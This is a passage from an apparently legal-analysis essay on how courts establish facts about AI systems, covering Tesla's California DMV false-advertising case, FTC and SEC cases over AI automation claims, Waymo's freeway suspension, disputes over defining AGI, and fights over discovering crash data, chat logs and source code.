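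Courts almost always decide specific factual questions, such as whether Perplexity's servers connected to Amazon's, or whether anyone spoke to the driver before Uber closed the account. These questions have yes-or-no answers that ordinary evidence can settle. Courts are almost never asked how autonomous a system is, and a statute that made judges measure autonomy in general would be much worse, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

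This reply works well for *Amazon v. Perplexity* and *Moffatt* but less well for Article 22, where the courts have had to use phrases such as "determining role" and "meaningful" intervention, which, like "autonomous", are matters of degree. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, because an employee could easily satisfy a precise rule, such as spending ten minutes on each file, without really deciding anything.

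Narrow questions also have a drawback, because companies can design around them. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, WSGR Data Advisor advised makers of AI agents to avoid direct connections between their computers and the websites their tools visit. That is sensible legal advice, but following it would not make an agent less independent or less able to cause harm. Likewise, a company that reads the Uber judgment may start interviewing every driver before it closes an account. The law will have achieved something if the interviewer can change the outcome. Otherwise, the next court will have to examine how the decision was actually made.

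Claimants do better to allege a narrow fact that the company's own records can prove or disprove, such as "No employee opened the file before the account was closed." A broad allegation such as "The AI decided by itself" leaves a judge with very few specific facts to find.

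## Claims about what a system can do

Courts usually compare an AI system's performance with what someone, most often the company selling it, has already said it can do. They rarely measure its capabilities themselves. The fact-finder must therefore establish what the claims meant to the people who read them and how the system performed. In the best-known case of this kind, the parties barely disputed the system's performance, although that seems much harder to establish than the meaning of the claims.

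### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state. It began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021 and served formal charges in July 2022. In its later press releases, the DMV dates the charges to November 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that the DMV set out its allegations in a motion that month.

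The California DMV's *Accusation In re Tesla Inc. dba Tesla Motors Inc. (Dealer)* (2022) challenges four pieces of text that Tesla published, mainly on its website, on at least five dates between May 2021 and July 2022. Two were product names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The third was a statement that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The fourth described a journey in which the owner gets in and says nothing, and the car looks up the destination in the owner's calendar, drives there, drops the owner at the entrance and parks itself.

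The DMV alleged that this text presented the cars as autonomous when they were not. Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims* explains that California law counts a vehicle as autonomous only at Level 3 or above on the SAE scale, and that Tesla's software is Level 2. Tesla had also published a disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV argued that the disclaimer contradicted the advertising and did not cure it. The disclaimer also let the DMV prove from Tesla's own website what the cars could not do.

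Tesla mostly defended itself on grounds that did not depend on showing that its cars could drive themselves. It argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, and that the advertising rules violated its right to free speech. According to the Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025), it also claimed a constitutional right to a jury trial. Administrative law judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the charges in June 2024, as WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe* reported.

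The hearing ran from 21 to 25 July 2025, and the DMV had the burden of proof. It planned to call two witnesses, neither of them to report on a test of the car. Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) might lose its right to sell cars in California* (2025) describes both from the DMV's brief. One was the officer who had investigated the advertisements. The other was Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who sits on the SAE committee for driving automation and was to testify about "the language of driving automation".

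The DMV hardly needed to test the car, because Tesla had told the state that the software was a Level 2 system while telling the public on its website that it was designed to complete trips with no action from the driver. Software designed to do that is not a Level 2 system, so Tesla could not easily defend both statements, however the car performed on the road.

The judge still had to decide what the words meant, and looked at the advertisements and at surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims. *FSD false advertising case*, from Electrek, a news site strongly critical of Tesla, quotes the main findings, in which the judge treated the two names differently.

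Tesla has long said that "Autopilot" refers to the system in an aircraft, which still needs a pilot. The judge accepted that the name was not "unambiguously false", but found that it followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers. A reasonable person could wrongly believe that a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant attention.

The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally, and that the sentence about trips with no action from the driver described its future plans. The judge pointed out that the sentence was in the present tense.

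Tesla's own survey seems to have hurt its case. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, Tesla hired a polling expert whose survey found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused about what the systems could do. "At least partly confused" is a loose category, and most buyers evidently understood. But the DMV did not have to show that most people were misled, because the question was what a reasonable person could believe. Tesla later replied that "not one single customer came forward" with a complaint, according to KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*. The lack of complaints is weak evidence against the survey, since people who misunderstand a product often do not know they have anything to complain about.

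The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars. She rejected restitution for buyers because nobody had established a quantifiable financial loss. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license and said it would suspend the dealer license only if Tesla did not address its use of the word "Autopilot" within 60 days. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend either license.

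A few days earlier, Tesla had sued in a Los Angeles court to vacate the order (Konnath 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Its main factual argument is that the DMV never proved that consumers were actually confused about whether the cars were safe to drive without a human at the wheel. So even this challenge is about what people believed, and Tesla is not trying to prove that the cars were autonomous.

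The decision is therefore poor evidence of how well the software drives. The DMV stated in 2022 that the cars "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles, and it used the same words in December 2025 and February 2026, although Tesla had replaced the software many times in between. The DMV could use the same words because the cars' classification had not changed. A car that went 10,000 miles without needing help would still be at Level 2 if its maker had designed it for a driver who supervises. The judge did not have to decide whether Full Self-Driving is unsafe or whether it had improved since 2021.

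### Proving that buyers saw the claim

Private buyers have to prove more than a regulator does. In a separate federal case, Tesla owners allege that the company misled them by stating on its website that every car it had sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed them to sue as a class. She inferred that nearly all of them had seen Tesla's description, because Tesla sells directly to customers and its website was typically the only written source of such detail. *Class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (Tushnet, 2025) quotes her reasoning that people spending thousands of dollars on a package would read about it first.

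On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order certifying the class. *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the three judges said the owners could not show that every class member had been exposed to the statement. Nobody has yet decided whether the statement was false. *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* (Law360) reports that the owners have asked the full court to reconsider the class ruling.

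If a court does reach that question, it will be harder than the one in the DMV's case, because the claim is about what the hardware could do with better software. A car that fails today may only show that Tesla has not finished the software. AI researchers have the same problem with elicitation. The owners' best evidence is probably an admission. In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that the company would have to replace the computer in older cars for customers who had bought Full Self-Driving. A jury would find that statement easier to rely on than an engineer's testimony about what the old computer might have achieved.

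### Claims with a number in them

US enforcement agencies have brought several cases in which the gap between claimed and actual performance could be counted. The agencies are the Department of Justice, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

| Company and product | What it claimed | What the agency alleged or found |
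|---|---|---|
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed more than 90% of purchases without a human | The true rate was effectively 0% |
| Presto Automation, drive-through ordering | Its AI removed the need for human order-takers | Humans had to help with the vast majority of orders |
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | 53% accuracy on general-purpose text |
| DoNotPay, a "robot lawyer" | Its service could do the work of a human lawyer | The company had never tested whether it could |

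In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. The indictment alleges that contractors in the Philippines, and later in Romania, completed the purchases by hand. It also alleges that Nate tracked its automation rate on an internal dashboard and that Saniger restricted access to it, telling employees that the figures were a trade secret. If that is right, prosecutors do not need an expert to test the app, because Nate was already measuring the automation rate in dispute. They still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Saniger knew the truth when he spoke to investors.

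Whether a court needs evidence of a system's capability or only of its performance depends on how the claim was worded. An automation rate of 0% measures what Nate's software did in the company's operations, which is not strictly what it was capable of, since a better-configured version might have completed some purchases alone. But Saniger had allegedly told investors about the rate at which the app was already working, so the prosecutors could ignore its potential.

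The Presto case, which the SEC settled in January 2025, shows that a claim about a system's autonomy can depend heavily on which workers are counted. A customer at a drive-through window might hear a synthetic voice and see no employee taking the order, while a worker in the Philippines or India listened in and corrected the entry. Bloomberg had reported in December 2023 that such off-site workers helped with more than 70% of orders. A figure for "orders without staff involvement" could be very high if "staff" meant only the restaurant's own employees, but very low if it included the off-site workers. The SEC also found that Presto's early units ran on another company's technology, which Presto had not disclosed, so for part of the period someone might have confused that technology's performance with that of Presto's own system.

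The FTC alleged in April 2025 that Workado had advertised its detector as trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. If half the test documents were written by people and half by machines, an accuracy of 53% is barely better than chance. Yet a detector could in principle score 98% on academic abstracts and 53% on everything else, and then both figures would be correct. The 98% claim was misleading because customers would use the product on ordinary text. A fact-finder who hears that a system is 98% accurate should ask what it was tested on before checking the arithmetic.

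US advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC can therefore prove a violation by showing that the company did no testing, without having to prove how well its software performs. In its September 2024 complaint against DoNotPay, the FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether its output matched the work of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the output's quality. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

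This rule is attractive for AI because it puts the work of testing on the company that knows the system best and profits from the claim. Its drawback is that a case can end without anyone learning what the system could do. DoNotPay's documents may have been as good as a cheap lawyer's for a parking ticket and useless for a lawsuit over an assault, but the FTC did not need to find out.

None of these four cases gives a later court much to rely on. One is an indictment, which is only an accusation. The other three settled, Presto without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no opponent cross-examined whoever produced the 53% figure. Companies with a strong technical answer might have fought, so the settlements are some evidence that the numbers were roughly right. But small companies also settle because litigation against the government is expensive.

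### Averages and single failures

A system can be very good on average and still fail badly in one kind of situation. On 11 November 2026 California barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from freeways. Several of its cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

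Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own safety analysis, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the analysis covers many miles, and injury crashes are harder to overlook than minor scrapes.

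The two pieces of evidence do not conflict. Waymo says that nobody crashed or got hurt in the freeway incidents, so they would not have appeared in the analysis even if they had happened before the end of June. The statistic also combines all kinds of road. If one trip in 10,000 encountered a closed freeway lane and the software got it wrong every time, the fleet would still handle 99.99% of its trips correctly. An average over all trips would therefore hide the failure, though a handful of incidents at closures could reveal it.

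A single failure is also stronger evidence about software than about people. If one taxi driver steers into a construction site, we learn very little about the city's other drivers. Waymo's cars run broadly the same software, so when several of them make the same mistake, the most likely explanation is a fault shared by the rest of the fleet. It was therefore reasonable for California to act on a few incidents without waiting for a crash rate. The restriction was also narrow, since Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week and where most of the favorable evidence presumably comes from.

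Which evidence matters more depends on the claim in dispute. If Waymo advertises that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, the record over 270 million miles is the right evidence, and a freeway incident barely affects the comparison. If someone sues because a car drove into a closure and hit a worker, the question is what that car did and whether a sensible design would have prevented it. Waymo could not answer that claim by proving that its cars are usually safe, any more than a surgeon could answer a claim about one operation with a good annual record. The overall record would be relevant again if the plaintiff argued that Waymo should not have put the cars on the road at all.

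### Artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This claim about capability has had legal consequences, but no court has decided what it means.

In February 2024, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, sued the company in a California state court and asked for a ruling that its model GPT-4 was artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so such a ruling would have excluded GPT-4 from the license. Musk withdrew the suit that June and then sued in federal court, mainly over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a largely commercial company.

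That case went to trial in Oakland in 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit had run out. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". That finding alone decided the case. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, point out that the verdict leaves open whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission. The meaning of AGI is even further from being settled, since the jury could have decided every one of Musk's claims without ruling on whether any model had reached AGI.

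Microsoft and OpenAI tried to keep judges from having to decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Under their agreement of October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration by OpenAI. OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so a great deal of money depended on the panel's decision. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of how far its technology progresses. An accountant can check both limits, and the panel seems to have little or nothing left to decide.

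They had reportedly done something similar in an earlier agreement, which, according to The Information in December 2024, treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. This is absurd as a definition of intelligence, since a fairly stupid product could make that much money and a brilliant one could lose it. But it is a much better contract term than the charter's definition, because the parties would know what evidence to bring.

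The charter's definition is hard to apply, even with more testing, because someone has to decide which work is economically valuable, whether "most" means most jobs, most tasks or most wages, and whether to compare the system with average workers or the best ones. A model might outperform nearly everyone at programming but be unable to repair a sink. Two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model is AGI because they understand the term differently.

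The term "Full Self-Driving" is imprecise, but in California the SAE levels and the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle supplied a cutoff that Tesla had already accepted for its own product. AGI has no equivalent. Courts often apply vague words such as "reasonable", so if a contract depended on whether a system was AGI, a judge would still reach a decision, probably by asking what the parties meant when they signed and by ruling against whichever side had the burden of proof. The decision would settle what the parties owed each other, but it would be weak evidence about the model.

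A specific claim about a specific version is easier to settle. "Version 3 of the detector labels 98% of blog posts correctly" identifies the system, the task and the score, so either side can run the test and the judge can see who is right. Releasing version 4 does not change whether that claim is true, whereas a company could replace its model several times before a dispute over whether "the company's AI" is generally intelligent came to trial. Parties who expect to litigate over a capability would benefit from writing the test into the contract, including who runs it, what tools the system gets and how many attempts it is allowed.

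## Getting hold of logs, data and models

The Katy family's lawyer wants Tesla's "collision snapshot" of the crash. In an earlier case over a death in Florida, Tesla told the other side and the court for more than a year that it had no snapshot, although it had received the file within moments of that crash.

### Which records exist and who has them

| Record | What it can show | Who usually has it | How it can disappear |
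|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle data | Speed, pedals, steering, which features were on, what the sensors detected | The carmaker's servers and the car's own computers | The company deletes or misfiles it, the car overwrites it, or an insurer scraps the car |
| Prompts and outputs | What someone asked and what the system answered | The AI company, and sometimes the user or the business using the system | The user deletes the chat, or the company never stores it |
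| Tool calls | Which files, programs and websites an agent used | Whoever runs the agent, and the outside systems it used | Logs expire, or are scattered across several companies |
| Model version and settings | Which system was running | The AI company | The company updates or retires the model |
| Visible reasoning | The working that a model writes out before it answers | The AI company | The company keeps only a summary, or nothing |

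Logs show what a system did, but an expert usually needs to test the model itself, in the version running at the time, to find out what the system can do. The model's visible reasoning may help explain an action, though it does not always accurately reflect what produced that action.

In *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, Robinson (2026) imagines an AI agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight. The company's ordinary records might attribute all of this to the employee whose account the agent was using. Microsoft is previewing a feature that gives such agents their own identities, so that the records show which agent asked for access. But according to Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny*, the sign-in and audit logs expire in 7 to 30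 days unless the customer sends them somewhere else. Logs left to expire will usually be gone before anyone hires a lawyer.

It can also be unclear who has a record. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates against them. Cen and colleagues report in their study of evidence in AI cases that Workday withheld data on who had applied for which jobs. Workday said the data belonged to the employers who use the software, although it was stored on Workday's own servers.

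A party may not know what to ask for. Authors suing Meta over the books it used to train its models wanted its download logs. Meta's corporate witnesses denied that one researcher's logs existed, but the company produced them in April 2025. The authors learned about a database of internal approvals only because a document Meta had handed over linked to it.

### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

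On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family settled with McGee and sued Tesla.

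The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla normally receives data from a car. The car's computer compiles the data into a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to Tesla, whose servers unpack the files and index them under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla can then make an "augmented video" showing what the car detected and what it planned to do.

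Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receiving the snapshot that night, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy too. At trial, Law360 reported, the team's manager, David Shoemaker, said the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident, but he did not know how or why.

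The police nearly recovered the snapshot about two months after the crash, when a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center. A technician copied what he could onto a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data on the day of the visit. Whether he switched it on matters because doing so can start software updates, which may overwrite deleted files.

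The plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla says it searched for both identifiers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had already produced all the car log data it had.

That August, five years after the crash, the plaintiffs got the computers back from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to check its contents. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy evidence. Deleting a file usually removes only the link to it, and the contents survive until the computer writes over them. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to extract the data. In October 2024, working from an exact copy of the computer's contents, he found the missing data within minutes. He also found the car's record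 that Tesla had received the snapshot.

The plaintiffs then asked Judge Beth Bloom to sanction Tesla, either by entering judgment against it or by treating Autopilot as defective without further proof. They accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. Tesla admitted having had the data all along, but called its failure to find the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Courts usually reserve sanctions this severe for willful or bad-faith violations that harm the other side and that a milder penalty would not adequately address.

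In April 2025 Bloom granted the motion in part. She did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had acted intentionally, and the only sanction she imposed was an order to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data. In another case that October, a Florida state judge found that Tesla had disobeyed discovery orders willfully or with deliberate disregard, as CleanTechnica (2025) reported. That finding concerned testing documents and is not evidence of what happened to the Key Largo snapshot.

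The plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the computers. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) quotes Mike Nelson, a lawyer who works on vehicle data, advising Tesla owners to make their insurers keep a wrecked car. He had seen insurers sell the salvage and the parts end up all over North America. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. If he is right, the Katy family depends much more on Tesla's own search than these plaintiffs did.

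### What the data showed, and what it did not

The jury saw an augmented video the hacker had made from the recovered data. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and plans a path straight through the parked SUV. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said that separate log data would show the radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet away, almost four seconds before impact.

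A car braking hard from 62 mph needs very roughly 160 feet to stop on a dry road. This car might only just have stopped in time if it had braked fully the moment the SUV appeared in the video, but it could have stopped easily if it had braked when the radar first detected the SUV, provided that the software could distinguish a parked SUV from harmless objects beside the road.

Tesla and the plaintiffs drew different conclusions from the same video. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said it showed McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, and called the data "amazingly helpful". The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it showed the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both claims can be true. The data was good evidence of what the car detected, but it could not establish how Tesla should have designed the car to respond.

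McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which in a Tesla overrides the automatic speed control, though the steering assistance can stay on. Autopilot can therefore be on while the driver is overriding it, so a judge should ask which functions were still working. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of wrongly telling the court that Autopilot was not engaged before the crash.

The logs could not record what McGee was thinking, but he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Bloom relied partly on this testimony when she let the case go to trial. McGee conceded that he had not been driving safely, but in her view that did not automatically make him solely responsible.

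### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

The jury did not give reasons, so it is hard to know how much the missing data influenced it. Thadani and Siddiqui quote an anonymous person familiar with Tesla's thinking who believed that the dispute probably had a "significant impact". Tesla called it an "irrelevant issue" when asking for a new trial. Nelson and the engineer Philip Koopman, neither of whom worked on the case, pointed instead to Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. Their explanation seems at least as plausible, since the jury had to decide on those faults.

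In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal, No. 26-10858, is pending in the Eleventh Circuit.

The plaintiffs argue that the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that McGee was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that none of these was standard in 2019 and that the plaintiffs had not identified any car of the time that would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects beside the road would make cars stop for imaginary threats, and that nobody needs a warning that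 distracted driving is dangerous. Florida law judges a product by the technology available when it was made, but a safeguard can be feasible before it is standard, and the plaintiffs say that Tesla released Autopilot before it was safe.

The punitive damages seem more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that Florida courts almost never allow them in car-defect cases, especially when the maker followed industry standards and someone else was mainly at fault. It also argues that, in this case, the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of the compensatory damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive award cut to three times the compensatory damages. These are legal arguments, so Tesla could win without anyone revising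 the account of what the car detected.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Most of the logs in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft come from users who are not parties to the case. The newspaper had used its own prompts to get OpenAI's models to reproduce its articles, which is evidence of capability. The best evidence of propensity, meaning how often ordinary users get such text, is in those users' conversations.

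The dispute began with a May 2025 order from Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that required OpenAI to keep its output logs, including chats that users had deleted. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" similar to the confidentiality of talks with a doctor or lawyer. The general duty to preserve new logs ended in September, but a narrower duty remained for accounts linked to particular web domains.

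The parties then argued over who could read the conversations. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. She refused to reconsider on 2 December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

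Wang treated privacy as one factor in deciding whether the request was proportionate. She relied on three protections: the sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see the material. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein found the comparison weak because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily sent their messages to the company. He also held that Wang did not have to choose the least intrusive option.

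OpenAI's strongest argument was that 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case. If that figure is right, about 2,000 conversations were still relevant, which could be plenty for estimating how often the model reproduces articles. The publishers also needed the irrelevant conversations, because without them they could not check OpenAI's search or calculate how common the copying was.

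Disclosing the chats still compromises users' privacy, because removing a name does not help much if someone has described their illness, employer and divorce in the same chat. Unlike OpenAI, the users had no lawyers representing them when the parties negotiated the sample.

Access to the training data went worse. According to Cen and colleagues, OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines (computers simulated on a larger one) to search the data for their articles. The publishers had spent more than 150 hours on this when, in November 2024, programs and search results on one machine were erased. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the publishers had used the machine. OpenAI later agreed to do more of the searching itself, by looking for the publishers' web addresses and for matching runs of six words. These searches could miss articles that another site had paraphrased.

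### Having to justify access without access

Cen and colleagues argue that these disputes are circular. A party that wants to examine a system has to explain why it needs to, but the facts that would explain it are inside the system. They call this the "privatization of proof", meaning that a private company controls the evidence and can demand a justification that no outsider can give.

One paper lists seven things that AI companies usually have and their opponents lack: the model, its data, internal documentation, logs, expertise, computing power, and the infrastructure for running tests. The paper argues that the last three get too little attention. In a case about software that scored teachers in Houston, the teachers' expert saw part of the source code but could not reproduce any of the scores, because each depended on the data for every other teacher.

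Their clearest evidence of the trap comes from TrueAllele, a program that analyzes mixtures of DNA from several people. It calculates how much more likely the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if they did not. Defendants have repeatedly asked for the source code to look for errors. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the code, and the courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

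In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose TrueAllele's code. It reasoned that the defense expert's own declaration showed she already understood the software's method, which patents and published articles also described. Her expertise thus weakened the defense's request, but if she had understood less, the prosecution could presumably have argued that she had no specific reason to see the code.

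In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code, with restrictions to protect the developer's secrets. The judges observed that a description of a method cannot show whether the code carries it out correctly. They also noted that the developer or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that Mark Perlin, who created TrueAllele, had co-written six of the seven peer-reviewed ones. The court called earlier rulings in the program's favor a "house of cards" because they had relied on the same evidence and on one another.

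The defense in *Pickett* had an advantage that most defendants lack. In an earlier case, a federal judge had ordered disclosure of the code for FST, a different DNA program based on the same kind of method. An audit found that FST discarded some of the less informative data, which its published method did not reveal, and that this could overstate the case against a suspect. The defense could cite this hidden error to justify its own request for access, but only because the court in the earlier case had granted access first.

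The 21 refusals are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they concern one product and judges who follow earlier rulings are not making independent assessments. Source code is also not always the best thing to request. A language model's source code would reveal relatively little about its behavior, which depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An expert would often learn more by running a few thousand prompts through the model.

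This kind of substitution is central to the three-part test that Cen and colleagues propose. In their example, a publisher has saved several outputs in which a model reproduced large parts of the publisher's paywalled articles. The developer says the model was merely predicting typical journalistic phrases.

The judge refuses the request at the first step if the publisher can already prove its case with what it has, or if it could not do so even with everything the developer has. Here the publisher has its articles and the outputs but cannot rebut the developer's explanation, so the judge moves on to the next step.

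The judge then compares the benefit $B$ of the requested access with the risk $R$ to the developer. The baseline is the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim, which in this example means being able to send prompts to the relevant models. The request passes if

$$\frac{B_{\text{requested}}}{R_{\text{requested}}} \ge \frac{B_{\text{baseline}}}{R_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Suppose that sending prompts to the model is worth $1 million to the publisher and has an expected cost of $100,000 for the developer, a ratio of 10. A tool for searching the training data is worth $3 million and has an expected cost of $200,000, so its ratio is 15 and it passes. A full copy of the weights is worth $5 million but has an expected cost of $50 million, so its ratio is 0.1 and it fails.

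Finally, the developer may offer a substitute that is just as useful for proving the point and has at least as good a ratio. For instance, the publisher might want to compare models released before and after an article appeared. If only the later models can reproduce the article, they probably copied it. If the developer has retired the older models, it might offer a search of the training data instead. The developer could also keep everything secret and let the fact-finder draw an unfavorable conclusion.

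The test is useful because it makes both sides say what a piece of access is for, but its arithmetic is less convincing. Cen and colleagues measure the benefit of access by what the requester would have to spend to replicate it. If a model cost $500 million to train, the benefit of getting a copy of its weights would be around $500 million. In the example above, the ratio for that request would rise to 10 and the request would pass, yet they expect requests for weights to fail. Judges would probably do better to use the ratio to organize the argument than to calculate it.

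The test would also have done little to help the plaintiffs in *Benavides*. Tesla said that it did not have the snapshot, and did not rely mainly on arguments that it was secret or irrelevant. A claimant in that situation needs to know where the company looked and to have a second copy that the company does not control.

### Duties to keep records

Discovery can only reach records that exist, so some governments are trying to make companies keep them. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organizations that use the systems, unless another law sets a different rule.

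These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Cars largely fall outside these articles because the EU regulates them under separate vehicle-approval rules. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot is not usually a high-risk use.

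Six months is also a short time in litigation. The *Benavides* plaintiffs asked for the snapshot four years after the crash. A company could keep its records for the minimum period and have none left by the time someone sues, although courts generally expect it to stop deleting relevant records once it anticipates a lawsuit.

The United States has taken a softer approach. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. According to Robinson, prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions and warnings, and of what the system itself did. They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve the evidence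 once an investigation begins.

The memorandum singles out zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. Prosecutors should ask whether a company's choice of this arrangement was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company might have a good reason for it, such as protecting medical information, but could still keep its own record of the files an agent opened and the messages the agent sent.

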